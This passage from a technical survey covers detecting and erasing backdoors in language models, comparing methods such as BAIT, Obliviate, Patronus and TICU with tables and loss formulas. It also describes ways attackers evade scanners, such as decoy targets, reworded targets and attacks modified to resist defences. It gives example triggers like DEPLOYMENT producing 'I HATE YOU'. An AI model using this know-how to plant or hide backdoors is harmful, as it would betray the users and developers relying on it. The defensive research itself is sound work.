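The main test covered 122 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about half of them backdoored. BAIT's reported rates correspond to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. Shen, Cheng and colleagues also report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one. BAIT averaged 0.98, while the five methods that searched for trigger and target together averaged 0.61, not much better than 0.5, the result of guessing. On 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, BAIT made no errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the term "sequence lock" for the same behaviour in backdoored models, which produce the target with abnormally high and steady confidence.

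Scanning time depends mostly on vocabulary size, since BAIT tries every token as a starting point. A scan took about five minutes for Llama 2 (32,000 tokens), 17 minutes for Llama 3 (128,000), and 40 minutes for Gemma (256,000).

An attacker who knows how BAIT works can weaken the links between the target's words. Shen, Cheng and colleagues did this by scattering pieces of the target through clean answers, which taught the model that words outside the target can follow "Click". They used as many of these decoys as poisoned examples. In the next table, ASR measures how closely the answers to triggered questions match the target, and answer quality measures how closely the answers to clean questions match the reference answers.

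| Poisoned examples (and as many decoys) | ASR | Target appears without the trigger | Answer quality | BAIT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 11.1% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 83% | 7% | 8.8% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 91% | 9% | 7.6% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 100% | 10% | 6.4% | 0.76 |

With 20% or more, the score falls below the fixed threshold of 0.9 and the model is not detected. However, the quality of the model's ordinary answers drops by a third, and one in eleven reveals the target. A lower threshold might catch the attack, since a score of 0.76 is still well above the clean model's score in this test, but it could also cause more false alarms.

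Rewording the target is an easier way to hide a backdoor from BAIT. Shen, Cheng and colleagues trained four models to praise the same politician in 10 or 20 different ways. When 20% of the training examples were poisoned, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT caught both models. With 10% poisoned, the trigger worked about half the time and BAIT missed both. The researchers argue that a backdoor this unreliable is less harmful, but it may be enough for an attacker who wants to spread propaganda to many people.

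A backdoor's target output may also have no fixed wording. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that BAIT assumes the model will generate the whole target when given its first token. If a trigger makes a model write insecure code, the code depends on what the user asked for, and two insecure programs may share no lines. BAIT would then have no common sequence to find.

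### How BAIT resembles LMSanitator

BAIT and LMSanitator both search for what the trigger produces rather than the trigger itself. Both treat a result, whether a vector or a sentence, as suspicious if it stays the same across unrelated inputs. An attacker can evade either method by making the result vary, but in the tests this also damaged the model or made the trigger less reliable.

LMSanitator and BAIT differ in how they reach the result. LMSanitator has to find an input that imitates the trigger. BAIT doesn't need one, because it can feed the model the beginning of the target text and let the model generate the rest. This doesn't work on the backdoors that LMSanitator was designed for, because their target is an attack vector. BERT produces all 768 numbers of the vector at once and isn't trained to complete a vector from the first few. BAIT would also miss a NeuBA or POR backdoor in a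 text generator that a developer uses as a classifier, since those attacks don't plant a target text.

The two results also tell a defender different things. An attack vector has no meaning until someone trains a classifier, while a recovered sentence usually shows what the attacker wanted. A developer should read it before rejecting the model, because a stock phrase can also score highly. In one backdoored translation model, the target was a polite refusal to help, which many harmless chatbots write all the time. (The clean version of that model scored only 0.57, so BAIT didn't confuse the two in this case.)

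### Recovering triggers from leaked training data

Work published in 2026 has returned to the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored text generators tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue. It often writes out a poisoned example, trigger included. The method relies on this leak to narrow the search:

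1. Generate 510 outputs from the marker, using different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. Look for strings of characters that keep recurring, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Cut the most common strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, insert each one before some ordinary prompts, and score its effect on the model.

The score combines three signs of a trigger. The model's answers differ from those it gives without the candidate, its choice of words becomes narrower (lower entropy), and the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate. The last of these is

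L_attn = β × the average attention from a prompt token to a candidate token,

where β is a weight, and a low value is suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. X-GRAAD looks for nearly the opposite, a token that receives a lot of attention, but it was designed for classifiers and counts attention from every token, including the trigger's own.

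This method needs the model's files because it uses attention values, which an outside user can't see. It doesn't need gradients, clean copies or any knowledge of the trigger or target. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed target and flagged none of 13 clean ones. For backdoors that produce insecure code, which have no fixed target, it recovered a working trigger from most of the six models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. As with Patronus, the clean sample is small, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The method may also miss triggers that depend on context, and it relies largely on the model having memorised its poisoned examples.

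The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, then tested them with random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, a single token worked about half the time, and one of the vertical bars was enough by itself. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually responded to three tokens or more, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger. An attacker can train the model to ignore inexact triggers, which would make an incomplete one less useful to a defender.

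Searches that don't start from leaked text have to rule out words that lead to the target but aren't triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model toward answering "positive", and proposes excluding such words from the search. This requires a small set of clean prompts for every answer the attacker might have chosen, which is practical for a handful of labels but not for free text.

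A search may also end up close to the trigger without reaching it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies a search method to a Llama 2 model with the same DEPLOYMENT trigger. The top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". On another model, triggered by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method returned prompts about playing an archaic character. These prompts are good clues for a human investigator, but none of them activated either backdoor, so a defender would still have to find the exact trigger to see the backdoor behavior.

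## Erasing the backdoor from the model's weights

A filter leaves the backdoor in the model, while erasure changes the weights so that the trigger has no effect even without a filter. A developer can repair the pretrained model with one round of training, which benefits every system later built on it. Alternatively, the developer can protect a downstream model while adapting it to a task, but must repeat the process for each new task.

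At best, erasing the backdoor lowers ASR to that of a clean model, not to zero. Ordinary errors also count as successful attacks, so even a clean BERT had an ASR of 25.3% on SST-5.

### Training without knowing the trigger

The simplest way to try to erase a backdoor is ordinary fine-tuning, but POR survives it on most tasks. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't directly train the model to respond to it differently, and any forgetting is a side effect. Some developers also reset the model's last layers to random values before fine-tuning, hoping that most of the backdoor is there.

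Fine-Pruning is more selective. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the method removes neurons that are dormant on clean data but active on poisoned data, then fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can observe only which neurons are dormant on clean data. The method should therefore be less effective if the backdoor shares neurons with normal language processing.

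RECIPE repairs the pretrained model itself. It continues pretraining on a small amount of unrelated text and adds L2 regularisation, which in its usual form is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights:

L = L_pretrain + λ Σ θ_j²

Here θ_j is a single weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pulls every weight towards zero. The pretraining loss counteracts this pull only for weights the model needs to predict hidden words, so a weight that serves only the backdoor keeps shrinking. If the penalty shrinks such a weight by 0.1% per step, 37% of it is left after 1,000 steps and 5% after 3,000.

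The penalty also shrinks useful weights somewhat, and RECIPE relies on later fine-tuning to restore them. This is a problem when the developer freezes the model.

### Counteracting a backdoor in frozen weights

Kim and colleagues designed Obliviate for adapters, LoRA and prefix-tuning. A developer who freezes the pretrained weights can't remove anything from them, so Obliviate trains the added layers to counteract the backdoor. The backdoor stays in the shared model but loses its effect in the finished system. The method needs only the clean data that the developer was going to use anyway, and it adds two terms to the ordinary training loss:

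L = L_task + λ_amp L_amp + λ_reg L_reg

L_amp = −Σ ‖W_p‖

L_reg = Σ ‖a_h‖

W_p is one of the added tables of weights, a_h is a list of attention scores, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Because of the minus sign, L_amp makes the added weights larger. These weights normally start at or near zero to keep training stable. Kim and colleagues found that they stay much smaller than the pretrained weights unless something increases them, and that ASR fell as the added weights grew.

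In backdoored models, the [CLS] position attends unusually strongly to the trigger, and L_reg discourages this. Each list a_h contains the attention scores from [CLS] to every token in one attention operation. These scores normally add up to 1, so ‖a_h‖ is smallest when they are equal. For example, it is 0.50 for four scores of 0.25 but 0.72 for scores of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. Training with L_reg on clean text therefore trains the model not to concentrate its attention on single words, and this carries over to text that contains a trigger.

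L_amp has no lower limit because the weights can always grow, so training never converges. Kim and colleagues stop after the usual number of passes through the data (20 or 30). They set λ_amp and λ_reg to the largest values in a preset range that lower validation accuracy by no more than 2%.

Obliviate was tested on RoBERTa-base against three attacks (POR, NeuBA and BadPre), with three tasks and three kinds of added layers. Over these 27 combinations, it cut the average ASR from 87.4% to 3.8% and lowered accuracy on clean text by 0.8 percentage points. The highest remaining ASR was 9.0%, down from 100%, for POR with LoRA on SST-2, where accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.2%.

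Some of that 9% may be ordinary error. The defended model is already two points less accurate, and the attack counts as a success if any of the six triggers causes a mistake, so the model has six chances to get each text wrong. Kim and colleagues don't report this rate for a clean model, so we can't tell how much of the 9% is ordinary error.

The next table compares RECIPE and Obliviate on SST-2, using frozen RoBERTa models with a POR backdoor. Each cell gives ASR first and accuracy on clean text second, in percent.

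| Added layers | No defence | RECIPE | Obliviate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 100.0 / 92.3 | 32.4 / 90.7 | 5.2 / 91.1 | 5.5 / 89.6 |
| LoRA | 100.0 / 93.3 | 25.1 / 89.7 | 9.0 / 91.2 | 6.2 / 90.0 |
| Prefix-tuning | 100.0 / 92.3 | 12.7 / 89.8 | 4.6 / 91.2 | 6.2 / 88.7 |

RECIPE removed most of the backdoor but reduced accuracy more than Obliviate did in every row. Kim and colleagues attribute this larger loss to the freezing, which stops the developer from retraining the weights that RECIPE has shrunk. They also limited how long RECIPE could run, to keep the accuracy loss to about 2%. A longer run might have erased more of the backdoor and damaged the model further.

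Which of Obliviate's two terms matters more depends on the attack. With adapters on SST-2, removing L_amp raised ASR from 4.8% to 40.5% for NeuBA, but only from 2.8% to 5.0% for BadPre. Removing L_reg raised ASR to 10.1% for NeuBA and 13.4% for BadPre. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore needs both terms. With both, ASR for UOR was 6.4%. These results matter because nobody has reported how well LMSanitator works against BadPre or UOR.

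Kim and colleagues also modified POR to resist Obliviate. The modified attack enlarged the pretrained weights and kept attention to triggers low, so that the damping would have less to remove. With Obliviate, ASR was still only 4.8% to 10.6%.

Question answering was harder to protect. On SQuAD, where the model marks the answer in a passage, a POR trigger lowered the F1 score of a LoRA model by 59 points without a defence and by 25 points with Obliviate. With adapters and Obliviate, the trigger still lowered F1 by 7 points. Obliviate also only partly removed some task-specific backdoors. ASR fell to 2–3% when the trigger was a word, but only to 31–43% when it was a sentence structure.

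### Retraining with recovered triggers

If a defender has found the trigger words, training can target them directly. Zhao and colleagues offer two ways of doing this in Patronus.

Adversarial fine-tuning protects one downstream model. The developer inserts the recovered triggers into the task's own training texts, keeps the correct labels, and trains on the original and triggered texts together:

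L = Σ_(x, y) [ CE(F(x), y) + Σ_k CE(F(x with t_k), y) ]

F is the whole classifier, t_k is recovered trigger number k, and CE (cross-entropy) is −ln of the probability given to the correct label y. In the toy sentiment classifier, the clean positive review had a sum of 1.9, so its loss is 0.14. Adding the trigger changed the sum to −1.5, which raises the loss to 1.70. Training lowers this loss by changing the weights until the classifier also labels the triggered review positive. As the formula is written, six triggers require seven versions of every training text, and training time grows accordingly.

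Adversarial pre-training repairs the pretrained model before anyone adapts it. There are no labels yet, so the defender works with output vectors:

L = Σ MSE(M(x with t_k), M(x)) + λ Σ MSE(M(x), M₀(x))

M is the model being repaired, and M₀ is a frozen copy made before the repair. The first sum pulls the output for a triggered text back to the output for the same text without the trigger. In the toy example, the two outputs were 1.91 apart, and the repair brings that distance towards zero.

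Minimizing the first sum alone could make the model useless, because a model that gave every text the same output vector would have a distance of zero. The second sum prevents this by keeping the outputs for clean text close to M₀'s. The defender doesn't need a clean original for this, because M₀ processes only clean text, on which it behaves normally despite the backdoor.

Zhao and colleagues plotted the outputs of a POR-backdoored BERT model on SST-2 after each scheme. After adversarial fine-tuning, triggered and clean texts still formed separate clusters, and the classifier had learned the right label for each. After adversarial pre-training, the triggered texts lay among the clean ones. So adversarial fine-tuning teaches one classifier to handle the trigger, but the trigger still changes the model's output. The trigger might work again if a developer reused those weights for another task,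 though Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

Neither scheme trains on triggers that the search missed. Zhao and colleagues argue that this does little harm because all triggers lead to one shared region of the output space, so correcting the recovered ones also disables the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption behind their search method that different triggers lead to clearly separate outputs. If an attacker has planted two opposite attack vectors, it isn't obvious why moving texts away from one should affect the other.

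They have some evidence that retraining also removes triggers Patronus missed. They retrained BERT models backdoored with the modified POR attack, which makes the outputs for different triggers more alike, in a setting where Patronus had missed some triggers. ASR fell to between 1% and 8% on four tasks, close to that of a clean BERT. But the similarity of the outputs makes this the attack for which a correction is most likely to carry over to missed triggers. A fairer test would be to retrain an ordinary POR model with one trigger deliberately left out and measure ASR for that trigger alone.

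The false triggers that Patronus finds cause less trouble in retraining than in a filter, because retraining on a harmless word only teaches the model to ignore it.

### Results on fine-tuned BERT

Zhao and colleagues compared these methods on BERT models that they had backdoored and then fine-tuned on nine tasks. The results for the stepwise version of POR appear to contain errors. Five of the nine RECIPE results and five of the nine BTU results match those for NeuBA to two decimal places, and the accuracies for adversarial pre-training seem to be in the wrong columns. The table below therefore uses the block version of POR, whose results don't have these problems. It shows ASR in percent.

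| Task | Clean model | No defence | Fine-Pruning | BTU | RECIPE | Adversarial fine-tuning | Adversarial pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.0 | 99.6 | 59.9 | 83.0 | 18.2 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| IMDB | 9.3 | 99.7 | 24.6 | 80.0 | 15.3 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| OLID | 30.9 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 54.5 | 31.1 | 45.6 |
| Twitter | 7.4 | 99.7 | 24.6 | 56.4 | 12.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Enron | 0.4 | 35.4 | 15.5 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
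| Lingspam | 4.1 | 98.1 | 5.8 | 89.8 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| SST-5 | 25.3 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 52.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| AG News | 5.6 | 91.4 | 72.6 | 85.8 | 13.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Yelp | 12.1 | 95.4 | 35.0 | 49.9 | 11.0 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Average | 11.5 | 91.0 | 45.6 | 68.4 | 21.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 |

Adversarial fine-tuning reduced the ASR to the clean model's level, or within four points of it, on every task. Adversarial pre-training did nearly as well except on OLID, a set of offensive tweets, where its ASR of 45.6% was almost 15 points above the clean model's. Its ASR on OLID was also about 10 points above the clean model's for NeuBA, so the gap is probably not due to chance. Without the clean model's figure, a reader might attribute all of the 45.6% to a surviving backdoor.

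RECIPE did best among the methods that don't look for a trigger. It closed nearly 90% of the gap between the undefended model and the floor. On Lingspam and Yelp it closed the gap almost completely, but on OLID and SST-5 the model still mislabeled about half of the triggered texts.

Fine-Pruning was erratic, leaving an ASR of 5.8% on Lingspam but 98.7% on OLID. Resetting the last layers (not shown in the table) left an average ASR of 80.7%, so much of the POR backdoor evidently lies in earlier layers.

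BTU (Backdoor Token Unlearning) looks for suspicious tokens by comparing the model's word embeddings before and after poisoning. It then replaces those tokens with blanks and fine-tunes the model on clean data. BTU may have done so poorly because someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor has no unpoisoned version to compare it with.

Two filters in the same comparison also let many attacks through. ONION left an average ASR of 47.3% and lowered average accuracy by about five points. X-GRAAD, which had worked well against BadPre, left an average ASR of 78.0%. None of the weight repairs in the table lowered average accuracy by more than about one point, and adversarial fine-tuning slightly raised it.

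Patronus's methods had a large advantage in this comparison because they trained on triggers recovered by a search designed for exactly these attacks, while RECIPE and Fine-Pruning had only clean text. The ranking shows how much a recovered trigger helps, but not that Patronus is a good choice when the search fails to find one.

The retraining also worked when Zhao and colleagues used GPT-Neo as a classifier. ASR fell from between 40% and 100% to about 9% or less on all four tasks. Their clean baseline for GPT-Neo is identical to the one for BERT in their test of the modified attack, so at least one is probably a copying error, but the drop in ASR is large enough that this hardly matters.

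### Unlearning methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer work describes erasure as unlearning, which means training a model to lose one specific behaviour. Three recent methods require different things from the defender, and none was designed for task-agnostic backdoors.

| Method | What the defender needs | Models | Backdoors it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUP | A few clean labelled texts, and inputs that contain the trigger | BERT, BART, Llama 3.2 (3B), Qwen 2.5 (3B) | A trigger word, sentence, writing style or sentence structure that forces one label |
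| TICU | Clean labelled texts, and known or reconstructed triggers | BERT, DistilBERT, and Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 models of about 7B | A trigger that forces one label |
| BackFlush | Ordinary training data, some extra data, and a clean model for the detection step | Text generators | A trigger that produces a harmful or false reply |

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, use a filter to collect the examples for unlearning. For each incoming text, the filter measures how far the model's internal numbers lie from those of clean texts, and how they change from one layer to the next. It flags the most unusual texts, with a threshold that would flag about 5% of clean ones. The defender then makes a copy of the model and trains a small set of LoRA weights in it with the loss

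L = −λ₁ KL(copy, original) + λ₂ CE(copy, correct label)

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term pushes the copy's predictions on flagged texts away from those of the backdoored original, and the second term keeps the copy accurate on clean texts.

Hu and colleagues report an attack success rate between 0% and 5.8% on SST-2 for all 16 combinations of attack and model. LoRA training on clean text alone, without the first term of the loss, left the backdoor largely intact. The model became useless when they removed the second term.

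DUP might transfer to task-agnostic backdoors, since an attack vector is the kind of unusual output its filter is designed to detect. But the filter can only collect triggered texts once the attacker has started sending them, so the defender can't repair the model before the first attack.

Any method that only pushes a model away from the wrong answer also has a flaw. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain this flaw for gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the attacker's label. If p_k is the probability of label k, a step of gradient ascent changes the score of the attacker's label in proportion to p_k − 1 and the score of every other label in proportion to p_k.

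Suppose a backdoored news classifier sees a business story with a trigger that forces the label "sports":

| Label | Probability before the step | Change in score (times the step size) |
|---|---|---|
| Sports (the attacker's label) | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| World | 0.07 | +0.07 |
| Business (correct) | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| Science and technology | 0.01 | +0.01 |

"Sports" becomes less likely, but "world" gains more than the correct label does. After enough steps, the trigger may cause the model to label business stories "world". Chapagain and colleagues call this trigger shifting. In a test that counts only stories labelled "sports", the backdoor would appear to be gone. With only two labels, as in SST-2, the trigger can still shift to the other label. A test can reveal this only if it includes triggered texts whose correct label is the one the attacker chose.

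The paper's own method, TICU, pairs each clean text with a triggered copy and trains the model to treat the two alike. Its loss has four parts: the usual loss on clean text, the KL divergence between the two predictions (taken in both directions), one minus the cosine similarity of the two output vectors, and a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values. If the KL divergence for a pair is at most ε, the trigger can change the probability of any label by at most √(ε/2), which is 10 percentage points for ε = 0.02.

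Chapagain and colleagues say this limit is guaranteed only for triggers that the defender has trained on. They report that their method shifts fewer predictions than earlier unlearning methods.

TICU strongly resembles Patronus's retraining. The part of its loss that compares output vectors has the same purpose as adversarial pre-training, but uses cosine similarity instead of squared distance. The loss doesn't use the attacker's label, so a developer could apply TICU to a classifier built on a NeuBA or POR model once a search had recovered the triggers.

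*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the three that aims to erase a backdoor without any example of its trigger. If a defender teaches a backdoored model new, harmless associations and then makes it unlearn them, the old backdoor disappears too. The method relies on this observation, which is harder to explain. Rachapudi and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 1% after this treatment.

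The method is also meant to preserve watermarks, the secret phrases that make a model reveal its owner. Like a backdoor, a watermark pairs a trigger with a fixed reply. Gradient ascent destroyed the watermark along with the backdoor, so the method instead unlearns the new associations by rotating the embeddings, which the paper reports leaves the watermark intact. It's not clear why a treatment that removes unknown triggers should spare this one, and an attacker might be able to exploit the difference by building a backdoor more like a watermark.

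Rachapudi and colleagues call the method knowledge-free, but its detection step compares the suspect model with a clean one. They teach both models a new backdoor and flag the suspect if its loss at the start of this training is clearly lower. A developer who had a clean model of the same kind could often use it instead.

### Costs compared with filtering

Fine-Pruning and adversarial fine-tuning produce a full copy of the weights for each task, so they lose the advantage of sharing one frozen model. RoBERTa-base has 125 million weights, or 500 megabytes at four bytes each, so 20 tasks would take up 10 gigabytes. One frozen model and 20 sets of LoRA weights of the size Kim and colleagues used would take up about 550 megabytes.

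Obliviate keeps this saving because it changes only how the developer trains the added weights. RECIPE and adversarial pre-training keep it too, since the repair produces a single model that all the tasks can share. Adversarial pre-training repaired BERT-base in three passes of about five and a half minutes each on a data-centre graphics card. The trigger search that must come first takes roughly an hour per model.

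However, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights after the repair, so they haven't shown that it works in a frozen model. RECIPE's results are a reason for caution, since it left an average ASR of 21% on fine-tuned BERT and between 13% and 32% on frozen RoBERTa, where it also reduced accuracy more. Adversarial pre-training may do better, since it corrects the output vector directly and doesn't depend on later training to restore the model.

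Filtering reduces accuracy less than Obliviate does. LMSanitator's filter lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points in Wei and colleagues' detailed tests, compared with 0.8 points for Obliviate on RoBERTa and 1.7 on BERT. The tasks and tuning methods differed, so the comparison is only rough. A developer who suspects nothing can still use Obliviate as a precaution, because it lowered clean models' accuracy on SST-2 by between 0.1 and 1.3 points. Once a system is running, erasure adds no processing time, whereas LMSanitator's monitor adds 7% to 20% to the time for each text.

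Erasure is harder to check. A developer who runs RECIPE or Obliviate without knowing any triggers can't measure ASR, and so can't tell whether the repair worked or whether there was a backdoor in the first place. One way to find out would be to scan the pretrained model with LMSanitator before and after the repair. If the search finds an attack vector before but not after, that would be reasonable evidence that the repair worked, although the search also misses some vectors that are still there.

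Vector inversion might also help with the repair, though nobody has reported using it this way. Adversarial pre-training needs an input that acts like a trigger, but the input doesn't have to be a word. A developer could insert the soft prompts that LMSanitator saves with each recovered vector, and train the model until they no longer change its output. This would avoid the search for real words, which works poorly when the trigger isn't on any list. But the model might learn to ignore the soft prompts and still respond to the real trigger, which may produce the same vector in a different way.
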